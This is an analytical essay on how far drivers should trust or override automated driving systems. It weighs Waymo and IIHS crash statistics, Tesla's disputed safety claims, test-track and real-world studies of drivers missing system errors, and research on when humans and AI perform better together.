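Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, tried supervised automation before giving it up. The company described the trial in its monthly report for October 2015. In the autumn of 2012, employees from outside the project used its cars on the motorway part of their commute. They drove to the motorway themselves, got into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them to pay attention at all times and be ready to take over, and they signed forms promising to do so. They also knew that cameras were recording them.

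The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but some stopped watching the road. One turned round while his car was travelling at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. The company concluded that people trust technology very quickly once they see it working, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It considered ways to improve the handover but decided to build cars that could complete a journey without human help.

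This is a company's account of its own decision, and it includes no figures for how often the volunteers looked away. Their cars also lacked the monitoring that Regulation 171 now requires, which warns an inattentive driver and eventually stops the car. Still, some of these drivers looked away even though they had clear instructions and knew they were on camera.

At the junction, a maker that followed Google's approach would have to build the caution into the car. A system that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres only if the car is travelling at about 28 km/h or less. If a cyclist could come into view 10 metres ahead, the car could slow to that speed before it reached the van, whatever the driver thought of the man on the pavement. The maker or a regulator would then decide how much delay to accept for safety.

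### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish challenges the idea that a human with final authority is always a safeguard. She describes how people can be blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Her term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

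A driver who has three seconds to spot an error the car doesn't signal could easily become a moral crumple zone. McGee is a less clear example, because he was looking for his phone when a glance at the road would have shown him the intersection. Elish's point doesn't excuse him, but it counts against a maker that cites drivers' duty to pay attention after selling them a system that lulls them into inattention.

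Defenders of holding drivers responsible can reply that responsibility makes them more careful. Experiments by Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, give this some support. Participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for only part of the task. Making drivers legally responsible for the whole outcome may therefore improve their supervision. But it can't give them time or information they don't have, and punishing them for lacking either is unfair.

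Removing the driver avoids this problem only where the system can manage alone. Waymo's cars work within a limited domain, and the company's remote staff can advise a car that requests help, but this is of little use if the car makes an error without detecting any difficulty. A privately owned car that drives itself only on motorways leaves the rest of the journey to its owner, including the junction with the parked van. She would drive less overall, but a larger share of her driving would be on the more difficult roads. This is Bainbridge's first irony again, although she would at least know that she was driving.

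### Steering together

De Winter and colleagues call it "traded control" when the driver and the system take turns. The driver switches the system on, supervises it and sometimes takes over. In "shared control", they perform the same task at the same time. They debate haptic shared control, in which the system applies guiding forces to the steering wheel or pedals that the driver feels while continuing to drive. Some lane-keeping systems that require hands on the wheel already do a basic version of this. A collision warning does not count as shared control, because the driver still has to decide and act alone.

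One car can use both shared and traded control. A driver may share the steering with a system that nudges the wheel while adaptive cruise control handles the speed by itself. Emergency braking is traded control even though the driver never asks for it, because the car takes over the brakes and can override her.

One of the three authors argues that haptic shared control could remedy six common problems of automation: loss of awareness, loss of skill, an unbalanced workload, changes in people's behaviour, and the misuse and disuse described in the first section. A driver who is already steering does not have to return to the task when the system reaches its limits. Another author replies that traded control is the most promising way to improve road safety. An earlier review by De Winter and Dodou found that shared control performed only slightly better than manual driving. Supporters of shared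 control answer that its aim is to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors, not to improve performance.

Researchers have rarely tested shared and traded control side by side. De Winter and colleagues cite only two studies that did, compared with 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 system. They eventually agree that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. That would favour traded control on a quiet motorway and perhaps shared control at a junction. In 2022 they assumed that cars on open roads still needed some human involvement, but this has since become less true in the areas and conditions where driverless taxis operate.

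With a haptic accelerator, the driver at the junction would already have her foot on the pedal, and she would feel it push back if the system detected a hazard. She could also ease off slightly if the system detected nothing but the turned head still bothered her, without having to decide that the system was wrong. But she would have to keep driving for the whole trip, and she could make mistakes when tired or distracted. If she pressed harder just as a cyclist appeared, the pedal's gentle push might not be enough, so the car would still need emergency braking that could overrule her.

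## What the safety record of automated driving supports

Most arguments for deferring to a driving system are based on the assumption that it judges the road better than the driver does. The best public evidence for this comes from Waymo's taxis, which drive at Level 4 with nobody behind the wheel. Their safety record is good, but the driver approaching the junction is in a different car with different software, perhaps in a town where Waymo has never operated. Whether the taxis' record gives her a reason to defer depends on what it measures.

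### How IIHS counted the crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, published an independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers in July 2026. Such comparisons are difficult because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas until mid-2025 US rules made driverless car companies report almost any physical contact. A simple count of reports would make driverless cars look much more dangerous than they are.

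Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this in *Rise of the machines* by reading the companies' accounts of each incident. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching the car. They also removed two with no usable account, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%.

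Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower.

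The result depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the incidents. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in all, and counting every one would put their rate at 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. The researchers excluded 308 of them, and Waymo's advantage would disappear if 139 of those should have been counted. That is unlikely, because the reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the incidents excluded across all companies. If 16% of Waymo's 308 should have been counted, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

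### How much 64 crashes can show

If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 typically varies by about 8 (the square root of 64) through chance alone. A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 48 to 80. Teoh and colleagues' range for Waymo's rate is 60% to 75% below the human rate, so chance cannot explain the overall difference. Most of the city results are much less certain.

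| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin figure is compatible with Waymo being either far safer or far more dangerous than human drivers there. The rate of crashes with cyclists, the kind that worries the driver at the junction, is also very uncertain. Waymo's cars had three such crashes, which gave a rate 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty range ran from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

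### Waymo's own figures

More recent figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In Austin, where Waymo had by then driven 21 million miles, the rate was 84% lower. Nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected at the human rate.

In its announcement of 24 September, Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes. It subtracts the number of injury crashes its cars had from the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance, so the result depends on its estimate of the human crash rate. Waymo bases that rate on police records for the counties where it operates, assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

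Weighting by location makes a large difference to the human benchmark in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, or 1.87 if 32% go unreported, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction brings the two sets of figures within a few per cent of each other, so most of the gap in San Francisco probably comes from location. The IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis are busiest. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Its benchmark is probably fairer for a taxi fleet, but its cars have a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers on either measure.

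Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This cannot explain much of the difference, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and its own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if robotaxis prove safer. That matters for a city's spending on road safety, but it doesn't help a driver decide whether to brake. The claim in Zipper's title predates the IIHS study and is now hard to defend for injury crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, though it is easier to defend for deaths.

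### Why deaths are harder to compare

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The simplest case assumes that they kill nobody during the test:

1. Let *R* be the probability of driving one mile without a death. The probability of driving *n* such miles in a row is *R*ⁿ.
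2. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as *R* implies, the test must be long enough that cars exactly that safe would have only a 5% chance of passing. So *R*ⁿ = 0.05, and *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(*R*).
3. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R* is 0.9999999891 and *n* is about 275 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their death rate were 20% lower, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing it with 95% confidence, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover even the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

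Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would have passed 275 million in July. Its vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. The law firm Hastings & Hastings describes a fatal pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved a Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after falling into the path of a third vehicle. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover.

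These crashes count no matter who caused them, because the figures for human drivers also include deaths that were somebody else's fault. With two deaths, the distance needed to pass the test rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million. Waymo's 271 million miles are therefore too few to show that its death rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The two deaths don't suggest it is worse either, since that rate would mean about three deaths over the same distance.

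The national rate is also a poor match for city taxis because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes motorways. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six. If they were in only two, the probability of so few by chance is about 6%, which is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% standard. A third fatal crash would raise the probability to 15%.

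Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its evidence is much stronger for crashes that caused death or serious injury. Its cars were in about 3 of these, compared with the 58 that the human benchmark predicts. If that count includes both fatal crashes, they make up two of the three.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should include these drivers in the comparison, because the taxis would replace some of their trips, but a sober, alert driver deciding whether to trust her own judgment should leave them out.

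Suppose drunk drivers account for 41% of fatal crashes but 2% of the miles. Everyone else then accounts for 59% of the fatal crashes and 98% of the miles, so their fatal crash rate is 60% of the average. Being sober would therefore be enough to put a driver well below the average rate for fatal crashes, though probably not as far below it for minor ones.

A driver would have to crash less than a third as often as average to match Waymo's rate in the IIHS study. Some drivers may be that good, but they can hardly know it from experience. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year and crashes at the average rate has a police-reported crash about once in 26 years. Almost half of such drivers would go 20 years without one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a driver is much better than average.

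Waymo explains that nobody has calculated a reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it does use simulations to compare its software with a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. It also cites a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims over 25 million miles than human drivers as a whole and 86% fewer than those in recent models. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains very little of this difference.

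Even a perfect comparison with sober drivers would compare the system alone with the driver alone, but at the junction the driver has both the system's judgment and her own evidence.

### From crashes per mile to one junction

To apply the override rule, a driver needs to know the chance that a particular action by the system is wrong. A crash rate is a poor guide to this, partly because it includes crashes that the system did nothing to cause. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes, or one every 5 million miles. If a taxi passes five junctions per mile, and all ten crashes happened at junctions, such a crash happens at about one junction in 25 million.

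Many wrong actions end without a crash because the road happens to be clear or somebody else swerves. If one wrong action in 100 leads to a crash, Waymo's system acts wrongly at one junction in 250,000. If only one in 1,000 does, it acts wrongly at one junction in 25,000. In the earlier example, a vague unease began to justify gentle braking at about that rate. Crash records alone cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. They also give an average over all junctions, but the driver needs the figure for side roads hidden by parked vans.

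Knowing what kinds of mistake a system makes may be more useful to her. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Nearly all of Waymo's own likely mistakes involved excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place. Driving too fast, which a passenger might fear, rarely seems to cause its serious crashes. The main possible exception was a collision with a child near a school at drop-off time, which is uncomfortably close to the situation at the junction.

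### New software and new roads

About 37% of Waymo's miles up to June 2026 came from the previous six months, and the IIHS data stop at the end of 2024, so both records include older software than what is now on the road. Waymo combines data from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse.

The best evidence that the safety record carries over to new software is that successive studies have found similar results, even though the software changed greatly over that time. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and note that a 2017 study found a rate 64% below for Google's cars and a 2024 study found one 55% below for Waymo's. These results support confidence in how the company develops and tests its software, and so give some reason to trust the next version before it has a record of its own.

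In a June update, Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and said its safety record had held up as it expanded to airports and across the San Francisco Bay Area. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes Waymo's recall that same month, after several of its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A driver who knows there are roadworks ahead should therefore take little comfort from millions of miles on intact roads. Waymo's main cities also get little or no snow, and its published comparison excludes motorways.

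### Why the record says little about a supervised car

A private Level 2 car may use different sensors and software from Waymo's, and its maker expects the driver to catch some of the system's errors. Its crash record therefore measures how safely the driver and the system perform together.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes an error that would cause a crash | every 50,000 miles | every 2.5 million miles |
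| Share of these errors the driver catches | 99% | 50% |
| Crashes with the driver supervising | one every 5 million miles | one every 5 million miles |
| Crashes if the driver never intervenes | one every 50,000 miles | one every 2.5 million miles |

The two cars have identical crash records, but a driver who stopped supervising would crash 100 times as often in Car A and only twice as often in Car B. A good record for a supervised car is therefore a reason to supervise it as carefully as the drivers who produced the record did, not a reason to override it less.

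To tell the two cars apart, someone would have to work out what would have happened without the overrides. Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing this after test drives in which a trained operator took control. A carmaker could try the same with recordings from customers' cars, but a published crash rate cannot replace that analysis.

### Tesla's claims and the missing evidence on partial automation

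Tesla has said that its supervised system, sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving, is up to ten times safer than a human driver. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes a 2026 Reuters investigation that found two faults in the comparison. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but it compared them with all US crashes, including minor ones. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks recent safety features.

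Figures from other sources give a rough idea of how much the first fault matters. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 reported crashes per million miles. In Waymo's benchmark for a similar set of cities, human drivers had 1.06 crashes per million miles when counting only those that deployed an airbag in their own car. A car of average safety would look nearly four times as safe as average if its maker counted only airbag crashes for that car but all reported crashes for everyone else. Correcting for this would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 2.6 times, before any allowance for newer cars, easier roads or the driver's own part in preventing crashes.

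In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the crash data behind them, and urged it to strengthen reporting requirements. Carscoops reports that a Tesla manager told Swedish regulators the system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures were based on American data and the assumption that every vehicle in the country was replaced by a Tesla using the system. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

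Tesla's system may make supervised driving safer, but the company's comparison is too flawed to establish whether it does, or by how much. Those flaws do not show that the system is dangerous.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate for other makers' Level 2 systems from federal crash reports alone either, because companies must report crashes involving these systems but not how far customers drive with them switched on. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) keeps its finding about Waymo separate from Level 2 systems, whose risks differ because drivers' attention tires and they trust the systems too much.

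A fair test would compare the same model of car on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and if they do so mainly on easy motorways, those miles will look safer even if the system contributes nothing. The test would also have to separate the effect of Level 2 driving from that of automatic emergency braking, which the same car may have. Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, or roughly an eighth of all crashes. That is a good reason for a driver not to interfere when emergency braking activates, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust a Level 2 system that is holding its speed towards a van.

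## How well drivers catch the system's errors and leave its correct actions alone

Errors that drivers miss are easier to study than needless overrides, most of which leave no record. Researchers can stage errors on a test track, and investigators can reconstruct them after a crash.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car on a test track for half an hour. The car steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h, almost without fault. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

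In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at least once. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The researchers had told them to step in whenever necessary, and the drivers got reminders if they looked away from the road. Sixty had also been told, during half an hour of training, that the system would not detect some objects in its path. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed.

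Nine of the 30 drivers who were reminded to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but were reminded only to watch the road. The groups were too small to show whether the added reminder raised or lowered the risk of crashing.

Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others at 3.8. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been trying to make sense of what they had just done. Inattention still played a part. Six of the 16 looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 trained drivers who avoided the obstacle.

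Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced these drivers more than the training did. Yet they had seen only how well the car followed another along an otherwise empty road, which was very little evidence of how it would respond to an object that suddenly appeared in its lane.

The experiments by Victor and colleagues show that a driver can look straight at a hazard, with her hands on the wheel, and fail to act. The 28% is not an estimate for public roads, because observers sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some drivers assumed that hitting the obstacle would do no harm. The experiments also had no comparison group driving manually.

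### Missed errors on real roads

Two fatal crashes in 2024 closely resemble the test-track scenario. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, summarises its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both crashes involved a Ford with a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, a car ahead of the Ford changed lanes at the last moment to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at about 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another car swerved around two stopped vehicles, and the Ford behind it hit them at about 117 km/h, killing both their drivers.

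In both Ford crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact, so both drivers failed to catch the system's error. Unlike most of the Volvo employees, these drivers were barely watching the road. The NTSB concluded that the first was busy with the car's built-in screen. His glances at the road were too short for him to notice the Honda, but Ford's attention monitor restarted its timer after such glances. The second driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Ford's monitor could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

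NHTSA had earlier found a similar problem with Tesla's Autopilot, which encouraged drivers' confidence but did too little to keep them engaged. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023.

Newer simulator studies support the same conclusion. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more monitored less attentively. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* included a comparison with manual driving, which the Volvo study lacked. Drivers reacted to hazards later and came closer to a collision when a hands-off Level 2 system was driving than when they drove themselves, though there was little sign that they looked at the hazards any later.

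Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on public roads. The drivers' cars used openpilot, an open-source system, either to drive or to record what the manufacturer's own system did. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, which left 6,206.

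In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of that group, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before, so taking over does not end the danger at once. This doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse, because a car that is closing on another keeps closing until someone brakes hard enough, and the recordings cannot show what the system would have done next. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, in which time a car at a steady 50 km/h covers 17 metres.

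Wang and Zhou also modeled how the drivers braked after taking over, and applied the model to the moments before each takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when their car was closing on the one ahead more sharply than the modeled driver would have allowed. Some drivers may therefore have taken over because they preferred to brake earlier, even when the system would have stopped in time.

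The collection contains only takeovers, so it cannot show how often drivers failed to step in when they should have. People who install recording equipment in their cars may also be more interested in the technology than most drivers.

### Takeovers that prevented nothing, and one that did harm

Waymo has used simulation to estimate what its cars would have done if their operators had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. After each takeover, Waymo ran the car's software in simulation from that moment on and checked whether the car would have touched anything. If the simulated car encountered another road user, Waymo also modelled how that person would have reacted.

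In simulation, more than 99.9% of the takeovers would have ended without contact if the operator had not intervened. The other 27, about one every 226,000 miles, were needed because the simulation ended in a collision that the operator had avoided. If these were less than 0.1% of all takeovers, operators must have taken over more than 27,000 times.

Not all of the other takeovers were needless overrides. Schwall and colleagues explain that only a tiny fraction were related to safety. An operator who takes over to park, for example, has not judged the system to be wrong. Some takeovers may also have prevented near misses. A driver may be right to brake even when braking turns out to have been unnecessary. In the earlier example with invented figures, gentle braking was worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of error, so it could be sensible even if it prevented nothing 999 times out of 1,000.

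Two of the simulated collisions resemble the junction with the parked van. In each, a vehicle hidden from view pulled out of a driveway without giving way, and the software braked once it detected the vehicle emerging. In one case this cut the car's speed by 23 mph before impact, but in the other there was too little time to slow much. The operators' takeovers led to better outcomes on the real road, though Schwall and colleagues do not say what alerted the operators.

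These results come from Waymo's simulation of its own 2019 software. Waymo also chose operators with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expected them to be better at avoiding collisions than people driving normally, so a private owner might have missed some of the 27.

Private drivers sometimes take over by accident. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes interviews with drivers who had unintentionally switched off Tesla's systems. One found this hard to avoid when moving the wheel to prove that their hands were on it.

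An override can also cause a crash. In October 2018, a Waymo car was travelling at 21 mph in the middle of three lanes in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. According to the official accident report, quoted in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, the test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and began to move into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist had just entered that lane to overtake, and the Waymo car hit the motorcycle and injured its rider.

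Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) says that the driver had not seen the motorcycle, which the system was tracking. In the company's simulation, the car slowed and shifted slightly within its lane, avoiding both vehicles. If that is correct, the override that injured someone was needless. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion and gives few details of the simulation.

The driver was right that there was a hazard, but he was wrong to steer into the right-hand lane without knowing it was clear. Slowing down would not have required him to know that.

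### Recent crashes that are hard to classify

In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. But according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It went straight on where the street ended and traffic had to turn right.

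The NTSB had established that the driver overrode the system, but it had not yet determined the probable cause of the crash. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame. The Next Web went further and wrote that, according to the NTSB, the driver had caused the crash.

It also had not explained why he pressed the pedal. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which might suggest that he wanted to go faster. If he did, and the system would have made the turn, he overrode it needlessly, with a terrible result. If he was unconscious or meant to brake, he was not judging the system. Drivers do sometimes press the wrong pedal, as the Volvo employee who had fallen asleep did when asked to brake after the test.

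Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, when other vehicles ran into their stationary cars on motorways. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to a report from Tesla to NHTSA, which recorded that driver assistance was on and the car's speed was zero. Popa describes a matching report for the Arizona crash. Tesla blacked out the accounts of both crashes, so outsiders do not know why the cars stopped.

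Electrek mentions two possibilities for the Florida crash. The system may have braked for nothing and the driver failed to get the car moving again, which would be a missed error. Or the driver may have fallen ill, in which case nobody could have overridden the system.

Electrek also matched a Tesla report to a July 2025 crash in New Jersey, where a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed the driver of a turning car. The Tesla's driver seems to have missed an error by the system. However, carmakers must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a report that the system was engaged is not enough to show whether the driver had overridden it before the car reached the sign.

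Drivers who fall asleep let the system continue by default. If it drives well until they wake, this counts as a correct acceptance, and if it makes a mistake, this counts as a missed error, even though they made no judgment in either case. A safe journey with a sleeping driver is some evidence that the system is reliable on that road, but it does not show that the driver was right to rely on the system.

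### When to depart from a formula

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when an expert should overrule a formula. Paul Meehl argued that simple formulas often predict at least as well as clinicians do, but he allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg, the doctor should reject the prediction, however good the formula's record. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly identifies an algorithm's error, and describe them as relatively uncommon.

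The broken leg is a good reason because it is a plain fact, the formula does not include it, and it nearly settles the question. By this standard, the trench beyond the junction is a good reason to override, the school's hours are a weaker one, and the man's turned head is weaker still. But a driver who looks for exceptions risks finding too many.

A driver may also reject a good system because she has seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

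A driver can reasonably lose confidence in a system after one error. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her car errs at one junction in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it errs at only one in 100,000. If it then makes one error in her first 1,000 junctions, the chance she has the worse system rises to about 80%, so she should supervise it more closely. But before she switches it off for good, she should ask how often she would make a serious mistake herself.

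### When a pair beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

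The same three researchers have since found much the same pattern with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second difference, and their results varied widely.

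Pairs of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. In a car, the driver might set the route and top speed while the system controls the distance between vehicles.

Campagner and colleagues show what a person and an AI need in order to do better as a pair. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question and the person then makes the final decision, but any answer they agree on stands.

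1. Each right override replaces an error by the AI with a correct answer.
2. Each wrong override replaces a correct answer with an error.
3. So the pair is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

If the AI is better than the person to begin with, the pair then does better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI.

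| Task | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 202 | 238 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 71 | 102 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 | 9 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 410 | 649 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 336 | 350 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 494 | 345 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
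| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 954 | 251 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In three studies, clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone, and in all three the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate, and when clinicians overrode it, they were wrong more often than right.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts for the four studies where the pair fell short suggest that clinicians were too ready to keep their own answers, even wrong ones. Clinicians whose first answer was right kept it against the AI's wrong advice about 85% to 91% of the time. In the knee study, however, the AI could have corrected the clinicians in 284 cases, and they kept their wrong answer in 238 of them.

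*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is a study of trivia contests, not driving. Teams of experienced players and AI did better than either did alone. The players failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. When players and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost no help in telling who was right. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, which gave the teams a good chance of doing better together.

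In another part of the contest, players decided in advance whether to let an AI teammate answer by itself. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing AI teammates, although 73% of these decisions came later than ideal. A driver makes a similar choice when she switches the system off before reaching a street it handles badly.

### How far these results carry over to driving

The most important difference is the error rate. In the seven clinical studies, the AI erred in 17% to 30% of cases, and a driving system that erred that often at junctions would never be released to the public.

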